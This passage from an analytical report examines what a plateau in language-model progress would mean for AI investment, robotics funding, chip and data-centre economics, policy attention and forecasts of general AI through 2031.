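| $89 billion (Prosus Ventures' forecast for 2026) | 8% | 6.1% |

The last row is the most relevant to a plateau that began now. It puts the share of the four companies' spending needed to replace the loss in robotics at 6.1%, more than twice the usual calculation's figure. Even that is too low, because a plateau would free only part of the $725 billion. If the companies cut their spending by 30%, they would save $217.5 billion, and replacing a $44.5 billion loss in robotics would take about 20% of that.

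Robotics is unlikely to get that much. By CB Insights' figures, it received $40.7 billion, or 8.7%, of the $469.3 billion that venture capitalists invested worldwide in 2025. If the companies gave all their savings to venture capitalists, who invested them in the same proportions, robotics would receive about $19 billion, less than half of what it had lost. In practice, only a small part of the savings would reach venture capital.

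### Why the money would not move freely

Much of the planned spending isn't available to anyone else, because the companies have borrowed it for a particular purpose or promised it to suppliers. About a third of the year's AI investment came from bonds, according to a Wells Fargo estimate in Mint. A lender willing to finance a data centre with signed customers has no reason to finance a robot that can't yet do simple household chores. If a company stops building because it can't borrow, that doesn't free up cash for other projects.

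When these companies have spare cash, they tend to return it to shareholders. Alphabet and Meta spent over $66 billion buying back shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026. If they invested less in data centres, resuming buybacks would be an obvious use for the money. Shareholders could put the proceeds into robotics, but they could equally well buy government bonds or property.

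A plateau in language models' ability might not free much computing power for other areas of AI. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and the company says it can't meet demand for its data centres. If the models stopped improving, customers would still keep finding uses for them, and serving those customers takes chips. Developers could reassign the chips they use for training, but they might well use them to answer more customer queries.

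Robotics can also absorb only so much money quickly. The average deal in PitchBook's count was about $27 million, so investing an extra $7.25 billion would take about 265 deals of that size, on top of the 1,009 that investors completed in 2025. Investors could instead put much more money into a few companies, but a company with ten times the money can't immediately hire ten times as many trained operators or find ten times as many unfamiliar kitchens to record.

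Money would move most easily inside companies that already work on both language models and robotics. Amazon runs language models and warehouse robots, while Google develops Gemini and robot models, and its parent company, Alphabet, owns Waymo. A chief executive can move a billion dollars between divisions without persuading outside investors. Shifting even 1% of these companies' spending to robotics would make a noticeable difference to the field. The benefits would go mainly to their own projects, though, and a small start-up competing with Amazon's robots could end up worse off.

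### What the telecoms bust left behind

Investors can lose all their money on infrastructure that remains useful. In the late 1990s, telecoms companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable. Many of them believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was closer to doubling every year. The Nasdaq Composite index, which contained many internet and telecoms companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. Global Crossing, which had built a network connecting several continents, went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of it for $250 million.

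The cables remained in place after the market collapsed. By common estimates, less than 5% of American long-distance fibre was carrying traffic at the time. Engineers could later bring the rest into use, and they could send more data through each strand by replacing the equipment at its ends. The cables' new owners had paid so little for them that they could charge low prices and still make a profit. YouTube, founded in 2005, and Netflix's streaming service, launched in 2007, both benefited from the cheap bandwidth.

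AI data centres would leave less behind than fibre networks because chips age much faster than cable. Companies usually spread the cost of AI servers over five or six years, whereas fibre can last 25 or more. A five-gigawatt campus would cost $200 billion, including about $140 billion for computing equipment. If that equipment lost its value evenly over six years, and the buildings, cooling and power supply over 25, the campus would be worth about $46 billion after six years, or 23% of its cost. A fibre network that lost its value evenly over 25 years would still be worth 76% of its cost after six.

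But accounting values don't determine whether a chip is worth using. Suppose an older AI chip and its cooling draw 1.3 kilowatts. At eight cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs about ten cents an hour. An owner who paid $30,000 and expects to use the chip for five years has to earn another 68 cents an hour to recover the price. If the rental price drops to 50 cents an hour, that owner loses money. Someone who buys the same chip for $3,000 at a bankruptcy sale needs only about 17 cents an hour, including electricity, and makes a profit.

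Old chips would therefore probably stay in use after their first investors had left, but for years rather than decades. How long depends on the electricity supply and on chip design. Where power is scarce, owners do better replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per kilowatt-hour. A bust would leave spare power and might slow the design of new chips, and both would keep old chips in use longer. The grid connections and buildings could last for decades, as the fibre did.

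Cheaper chips would not solve the main problem in robotics, which is the cost of collecting varied robot recordings. The largest training run for Meta's RoboJEPA used about 10²³ arithmetic operations. A modern chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 69,000 hours, which would cost roughly $140,000 at $2 an hour or $35,000 at 50 cents. Either sum is small compared with the cost of collecting thousands of hours of recordings. Cheaper chips would still help, because the full RoboJEPA project needed many more experiments and Xiaomi lacked the computing power to test all of its recordings. They would help most with video and simulation, where computing is a large part of the cost.

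### The reception of GPT-5

After OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, many people concluded that language models had stopped improving, although most measurements show that they had not. The episode is a small natural experiment in how belief in a plateau affects investment and politics when no plateau has occurred.

GPT-5 disappointed the press after OpenAI had raised expectations for more than two years. In *The New Yorker*, Cal Newport asked what would happen if AI didn't get much better than this, and the *Financial Times* asked whether it was hitting a wall. Many users were more annoyed that OpenAI had suddenly removed GPT-4o, whose friendlier manner they preferred, and the company soon restored it for paying customers. Some of the disappointment therefore had little to do with GPT-5's abilities.

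The conclusion suited people in Washington who opposed strict regulation. Within two days, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, posted that predictions of a rapid take-off towards superhuman AI had been wrong, and noted that the leading models performed about equally well. Several companies can reach the same level while that level is still rising, so similar performance doesn't show that progress has stopped. His post does show how quickly a single product can become part of a political argument.

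Share prices hardly reacted to the release of GPT-5. On 19 August, Nvidia fell by 3.5% and Palantir, a data analysis company, by about 9%. Reporters linked these falls to a study claiming that 95% of companies' trials of generative AI had brought no measurable return, and to a remark by Sam Altman that investors were overexcited about AI. GPT-5 also contributed to the mood, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the study and Altman's remark. By the end of October, Nvidia had become the first company worth $5 trillion.

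Robotics funding showed no clear reaction. PitchBook counted 263 robotics deals in the second quarter of 2025, 245 in the third and 249 in the fourth. The drop of 18 is within the range expected from chance, since a count of about 250 easily varies by 16 or so from quarter to quarter. In September, a month after GPT-5's release, Figure raised more than $1 billion. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* reports that its forecast of a decline in humanoid investment was wrong, as the total rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. Figure accounted for much of that.

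Investors put more money into both Figure and language models, with Anthropic also raising $13 billion in September. Figure must have begun negotiating before August, so its success shouldn't be read as money leaving language models. The episode is weak evidence about contagion and reallocation, because neither can begin until investors withdraw from language models. It does suggest that a disappointing release and a few weeks of bad press aren't enough to make them withdraw.

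The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising after critics concluded from GPT-5 that progress had stalled. The critics were right that pretraining had stalled, since OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved that year, but they wrongly assumed that the models' capabilities had stalled too.

### Researchers who change fields

Researchers can move more easily than data centres, and some already have. Louis Castricato studied language models for eight years before leaving Brown University to found Overworld, which builds interactive game worlds. He told the Associated Press that fundamental research on language models was over and "now it's just applications." Yann LeCun left Meta for AMI Labs, and Jack Parker-Holder, who had led work on world models at Google, co-founded Emulate with several former colleagues.

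These are individual stories, and they don't show how many researchers have moved or how many went the other way. They also come from a period when language models were improving quickly, so a plateau can't have caused these moves. They do show that researchers can leave a field because it has become less interesting to them, well before its results stop improving. Castricato's view that only applications remained looks doubtful given the drop in pretraining loss later in 2026, but he had left by then.

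A real plateau would probably bring more such moves, as it did when researchers left game-playing AI for language models. Much of their knowledge would transfer, because training a large robot policy involves many of the same problems as training a language model, such as keeping thousands of chips busy and filtering bad data. Someone from a language model company knows less about worn gears or why a camera cable comes loose, and has to learn about them by working with the hardware. World-model companies would therefore probably find it easier to hire these people than robot makers would. Unlike universities, these companies may also be able to afford the salaries, if investors are still willing to fund them.

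### What the public and lawmakers notice

For most people, AI probably means chatbots. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that 34% of American adults had used ChatGPT, about twice as many as in 2023. Driverless taxis operated in only a handful of cities at the time, and almost nobody had a humanoid robot at home. What people have used is only indirect evidence of what they picture when they hear "AI". But if most people do think of chatbots, a plateau in language models would make AI as a whole seem to have stopped advancing, even if warehouse robots were improving every month.

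In another Pew survey from 2025, 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. That year, only 13% of drivers surveyed by the American Automobile Association said they would trust a self-driving car to carry them. Waymo already had a good safety record by then, so public trust can lag well behind a technology's performance. A plateau in chatbots might calm some of the people who are concerned about AI, such as those who fear for office jobs, but it seems less likely to reassure someone who is afraid of driverless cars.

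Most of the evidence about what lawmakers know is commentary. The Decoder's *Researchers warn US politics is repeating its ChatGPT mistake with world models*, relaying Politico, quotes Russell Wald, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. He says he warned Congress about language models before ChatGPT appeared and was ignored, and that many lawmakers don't know what a world model is. He may well be right, but he hasn't surveyed them, and his institute exists partly to advise them on such matters.

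Wald thinks world models raise problems that rules for chatbots won't solve, particularly in surveillance, the labour market and autonomous weapons. A language model plateau could make lawmakers neglect these problems even more. Those who took a disappointing chatbot to mean that AI was slowing down, as Sacks did, would have little reason to learn about a different technology that was speeding up. Competition with China pushes lawmakers to pay more attention to robotics. American technology companies are lobbying for a national robotics strategy, and a humanoid made by the Chinese phone company Honor recently ran a half-marathon faster than any person has, which politicians can grasp more easily than a loss curve.

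Opposition to data centres is better documented. In November 2026, data centres lost 40 of 41 American ballot measures. These results are stronger evidence than a survey because votes have consequences, but they come from places where somebody objected strongly enough to organise a ballot. They also don't show why people objected, and someone who voted against a data centre over electricity bills may still use a chatbot every day.

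Reuters reports that the Democrats' success in the same elections has made investors worry about tougher regulation and slower construction. A plateau could add to the opposition by weakening the main argument for building data centres, that more computing power will bring much better AI. According to Constantin, the AI100 panel already finds no sign of AI's economic impact in national statistics or companies' returns. A town promised a share in the benefits of AI might reasonably ask what it was getting for its water and electricity. World-model companies would face the same opposition, because counties that refuse data centres do so whether the chips would train chatbots or robots.

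## What a plateau would do to the course of AI capabilities

Investors could react to a plateau within months, but its effect on what AI can do would take years to show and would depend on whether robotics had stalled too. A stall here means a lasting slowdown, not a complete stop. Language models and robotics can each keep advancing or stall, which gives four cases. The descriptions below extend five years ahead, to the end of 2031.

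### Four cases for the end of 2031

If language models and robots both keep improving, AI could do most well-specified computer work that takes a person weeks. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes a similar scenario of continued progress, in which AI systems complete many month-long professional tasks and learn on the job to some extent, while robots handle some complex tasks outside factories and warehouses. Home robots would probably still need help sometimes, because the last few failures are the slowest to remove. Measurements from late 2026 favour continued progress in both language models and robots for the next year or two. Robots combining skills in ways nobody had recorded would be a good sign that this progress was lasting. Xiaomi's model managed this in only 32% of attempts.

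If language models plateaued while robots kept improving, office workers would have cheap assistants that still needed someone to check their work on long projects. Driverless taxis could run in many more cities, and robots could pick, sort and fold in most workplaces prepared for them. The robots would still misjudge unusual situations, such as a half-full glass that someone may be coming back for. This case is most likely if the cause of the plateau is specific to text, such as a shortage of good writing or an industry limit based on log-perplexity. It is also more plausible because robotics depends only weakly on better language models, although the estimates given earlier suggest that progress in robotics would slow by about a third. Early on, log-perplexity would stop falling on several kinds of text and time horizons would lengthen more slowly, while new recordings would keep making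 robots better at tasks they had not practised.

Language models could also keep improving while robotics stalled, which Hobbs and colleagues call "Digital-Only AI". AI could then design a factory and write its software, but people would have to install the pipes. Even so, Forethought estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* that AI directing human workers might raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive, running organisations three times as well and doubling the number of manual workers. These are rough guesses about AI far better than today's. The shortage of varied recordings and the high cost of precision make a robotics stall plausible. A complete stall is less likely while language models improve, because better models also write better programs for robots. The warning sign would be robots succeeding more often at practised tasks but not in new homes.

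If language models and other areas of AI stalled together, the cause would most likely be something they share, such as chips, electricity or investors' money. AI would automate roughly what it can today, but in more places and at lower cost. Weather forecasts could still improve from better observations. Companies would cancel data centres, and training runs would stop growing. The rental price of AI chips would help identify the cause, because it would rise if chips were scarce and fall if investors or customers had lost interest.

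Outsiders might take more than a year to notice a language model plateau from time horizons alone. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that range covers 15 months of progress. A company that did not release its best model would also seem to have plateaued. Epoch AI's test for acceleration could help detect a plateau if researchers added flattening curves to the ones it compares.

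### What would keep improving

Hobbs and colleagues use the speed of passenger aircraft as their example of a stall. It rose quickly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases steeply near the speed of sound. But the number of passengers airlines carried grew from about 100 million in 1960 to about 4.5 billion in 2019, and aircraft came to use much less fuel per seat. Existing language models could likewise become cheaper and more widely used during a plateau.

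Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a test of language understanding became 280 times cheaper between 2022 and 2024. Prices fell partly because developers train small models to imitate better large ones, and these savings would shrink once the small models had caught up. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 30% a year. At that rate alone, a task that costs $10 today would cost $2.70 in five years. If better chips and software together cut the cost to a third each year, the task would cost about four cents by then.

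Lower prices can also let people solve harder problems with the same model. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5% of attempts. If the attempts are independent and a program can check the answers, 50 attempts would find a solution 92% of the time. A company that can't afford 50 attempts today might run them routinely in 2031. Extra attempts wouldn't help with work that is expensive to check, such as deciding which product to build.

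Companies could still get much more out of existing AI models, according to an opinion piece in The National. It cites Stanford's AI Index, in which 88% of organisations surveyed used AI in at least one business function in 2025, but the use of AI agents was below 10% in almost every function. The Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis found that generative AI accounted for 5.7% of working hours in August 2025. The column argues that companies need time to connect models to their own data and redesign how people work, so they would have years of useful work to do even if model progress slowed.

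These figures are over a year old, and another possible explanation for companies' low use of agents is that agents make too many mistakes. If so, much of the backlog would have to wait for better models. The column also cites METR's experiment, in which AI tools slowed programmers down, and blames organisational bottlenecks for the result. But those programmers were working individually on code they knew well, so weak tools explain the slowdown at least as well as poor organisation does. Adoption would probably grow for years after a plateau, fastest in jobs where someone can quickly check whether the model was right.

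Engineers would also keep improving the tools around the models. They could build more aids like the cursor that helped language models guide a robot arm.

Robots would benefit from faster models as well as cheaper ones. When language models controlled a legged robot directly, they produced about 0.3 commands a second, but the robot needed about 83, roughly 280 times as many. If engineers could triple the speed of models at a given level of ability every year, they would close that gap in about five years, or in about eight if they could only double it. A robot could benefit much sooner if a small policy controlled its legs and the language model produced a decision every second or so. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, includes a plateau scenario in which smaller, cheaper models running on local machines become the main area of progress.

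### What would be lost

The largest loss would be further improvement in the help that AI gives to research. Researchers would keep the help they already have. Anthropic's staff, biologists and robotics engineers could still use Claude to write code and run experiments.

How much losing this speedup would matter depends partly on how large it is now. METR's main estimate is that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At the low end, there would be little speedup to lose so far.

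Future gains could be much larger. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Five years of research at twice the old pace would produce ten years' worth of progress. If the pace instead doubled every year, from 2 to 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the old pace, the total would be 62 years' worth. Chip shortages would almost certainly prevent that, but even a tenth of the difference would add about five years' worth of progress.

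A plateau in language models would hold back robotics less than fields whose experiments run entirely on computers. For example, a robotics laboratory might spend 40% of its time on software and 60% on building and testing machines. If today's AI halves the software work, the laboratory goes 1.25 times as fast as it would without AI. Even if AI eliminated the software work, the laboratory would go only 1.67 times as fast, unless better simulations also replaced some of the tests. A plateau at today's level would therefore reduce the speed this laboratory could have reached by at most a quarter.

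### Whether robots could start a loop of their own

Robots might make up for some of this loss if they could speed up their own progress, either by building more robots and factories or by recording data that engineers use to train better policies.

Binder (2026) argues for the first kind of loop in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Today a company gains little from building factories it can't staff. People consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots could do the work, factories could produce their own workers, and the economy could put far more of its output into new factories.

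To estimate the speed, Binder uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The standard version of this calculation looks for the fastest growth rate g at which every industry can supply the others:

x = A·x + g·B·x

Here x lists each industry's yearly output. A gives the materials, energy and replacement parts that each unit of output uses up, and B gives the machines and buildings needed to produce it. In a made-up economy with one industry, each dollar of output might use up 40 cents of output and require 90 cents' worth of machinery. The growth rate g would then be (1 − 0.4)/0.9, or 67% a year, and the economy would double in just over a year. If it needed twice as much machinery, doubling would take about two years.

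Using the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double roughly every year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If half of the output went to people, doubling would take about 20 months. Growth would be slower at first. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time, and robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

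This argument has a bigger weakness than the price of robots. Ignoring electricity and repairs, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labor paid at $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks. If it worked at a quarter of human speed, as Figure's package sorter does, it would take under six months.

Reliability is a more serious problem. Binder argues that even if one task in 20 could not be automated, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that robots do the other 19 tasks without help. In the earlier warehouse example, one worker could look after ten robots at 99% reliability but only two at 95%. If robots needed that much supervision, production would need more workers long before it had grown 20-fold.

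A language model plateau also removes Binder's starting assumption that AGI arrives first. He says current systems are not close to it. Without AGI, people would have to design the factories, fix their software and manage their suppliers. Robots could still make factories cheaper to build and run, but the economy would grow only as fast as the human part of the work allowed.

Even with very capable AI, physical growth takes time. Forethought estimates that AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology takes between one and four years. A developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, but manufacturers would need years to build millions of robots, even from a perfect design. Factories also need land, permits and grid connections. Binder expects that if one state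 or country refused them, another would accept. That may be true over decades, but it doesn't help much in predicting the next five years.

The data loop, in which robots collect training data as they work, could begin without AGI. If Xiaomi's trend holds, reaching 99% success would take about 800 million hours of recordings. A fleet of 50,000 robots working ten hours a day would collect that much in about four and a half years. But customers are unlikely to buy 50,000 robots that fail a quarter of the time, and a robot that folds the same towels every day would collect mostly repetitive data.

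Self-driving cars have tested the data loop, with discouraging results. Tesla can draw on data from millions of customers' cars. Yet METR's 2025 comparison, which Hobbs and colleagues use, found that the time Teslas could drive without human intervention doubled only every 20 months, the slowest improvement among seven kinds of task. Waymo has a very good safety record with a much smaller fleet, so the amount of data is evidently only part of what a company needs.

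A successful industrial loop could end some language model plateaus. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes loops that improve AI software, chip designs and the production of chips. Robots that built chip factories and power stations would contribute to chip production. If language models had stalled for lack of computing power, the extra chips could allow them to start improving again a few years later. More chips would help less if the problem was a lack of good text.

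### How forecasters treat a plateau

Hobbs and colleagues published their scenarios in February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025. They think AI progress could plausibly stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030, and they deliberately give no probabilities. To make the scenarios concrete, they extrapolate time horizons at 50% success for several kinds of task. For driving, the time horizon is how long a car can go without human intervention.

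| Task | Doubling time in 2025 data | Mid-2030 if progress stalls | If it slows | If it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Using a computer to achieve a goal | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month |
| Controlling a simulated robot arm | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Driving | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

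In the stall scenario, task lengths double once more and then stop growing. In the slow scenario, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before. The table shows that forecasts for physical tasks can be lower because they start from shorter tasks, even when progress is not slower. The simulated robot arm was improving slightly faster than software engineering, but it started from tasks of under two minutes. LingBot-VLA's much lower success rate outside simulation suggests that tasks are harder still for real arms.

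GPT-5.2's time horizon of about six hours is already longer than the four hours in the stall scenario for software engineering in 2030. A plateau that began now would leave the world with considerably better models than Hobbs and colleagues describe.

They also vary each scenario by letting some abilities advance faster than others, but none of the eight variants holds language ability constant while robots improve. In the closest variant, "Simple Robots", physical manipulation rises from 2 to 3 on the OECD's five-point scale, where 5 is about human level, but language also rises from 3 to 4.

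The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, similarly treats a slowdown or plateau, steady progress and a sharp acceleration as plausible by 2030. The two groups exchanged ideas, and Hobbs and colleagues thank the report's writing team for its input, so the agreement is not independent support. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* also includes a slow path, in which AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks.

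*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting. The survey asks for probabilities, but makes it hard for respondents to express an expectation of a plateau. One question asks which of three scenarios will best match the world at the end of 2030. Even in the slowest, household robots can make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Someone who expects robots to remain worse than that has no better option than this scenario, so the share for slow progress can't be read as the chance of a plateau.

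The panel is still useful for comparison with the AI companies. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of its forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a survey from April and May 2026, experts predicted a larger impact from AI than they had nine months earlier. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, but it doesn't require robots.

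The AI Futures Project takes almost the opposite view. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI automates programming in early 2027 and then takes over AI research. The project presented 2027 as a plausible date rather than a certainty. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put actual progress several months ahead of the scenario. A plateau in language models would stop the scenario at an early step, because everything later depends on AI that does AI research.

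In July 2026, 112 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning new tasks from video would cost under $20,000 before 2030. The price is the easier condition to meet, since Binder reports that Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Learning from video is harder, but a robot could learn a new task that way and still drop one plate in ten. The forecast could therefore come true even if few people find home robots useful.

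### What a plateau would mean for general AI

How much a language model plateau should change a forecast of general AI depends on what the forecaster thinks general AI requires. If the definition covers only office work, as the Forecasting Research Institute's does, a plateau should push the forecast date back a long way, and progress in robotics would hardly matter. The main exception would be if a different method replaced language models, as diffusion models replaced GANs.

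Binder's view implies a similar delay for a different reason. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. If he is right, a plateau in language models below that level would delay general AI in both offices and factories. Better robot policies might supply some of the missing skills, but not the ability to run a company's accounts.

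People who think AI has to learn from the physical world or from its own experience should change their forecasts much less. LeCun, for instance, never expected language models to reach human-level intelligence. A plateau might draw more researchers to his preferred methods, but they would get less help with programming than if language models kept improving, and they might get less funding.

Other definitions require physical skill as well as knowledge. One long-running Metaculus question on general AI requires a system that can assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, in addition to passing tests of conversation, knowledge and programming. Under such a definition, the arrival date of general AI depends on whichever ability comes last. If language models are already good enough to pass the written tests, a plateau would barely affect that date, which would depend on robotics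 instead. But progress in robotics alone would not be enough if language models plateaued just short of passing.

If language models plateau, people who expect AI to automate AI research should revise their forecasts the most. Those forecasts depend on language models improving until they can do the work of AI researchers, so a plateau would remove the reason for expecting general AI soon.

Few people are certain of any one view, but a forecast can combine several. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that better language models are the way to general AI, and a 40% chance that AI must learn from the physical world. They put the chance of general AI within ten years at 50% if the first view is right and 20% if the second is, which gives 38% overall. If a plateau lowers these figures to 15% and 18%, the total falls to about 16%. The plateau would also be evidence for the second view,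 but raising that view's probability from 40% to 60% would raise the total only to about 17%, because general AI within ten years is unlikely on that view too.
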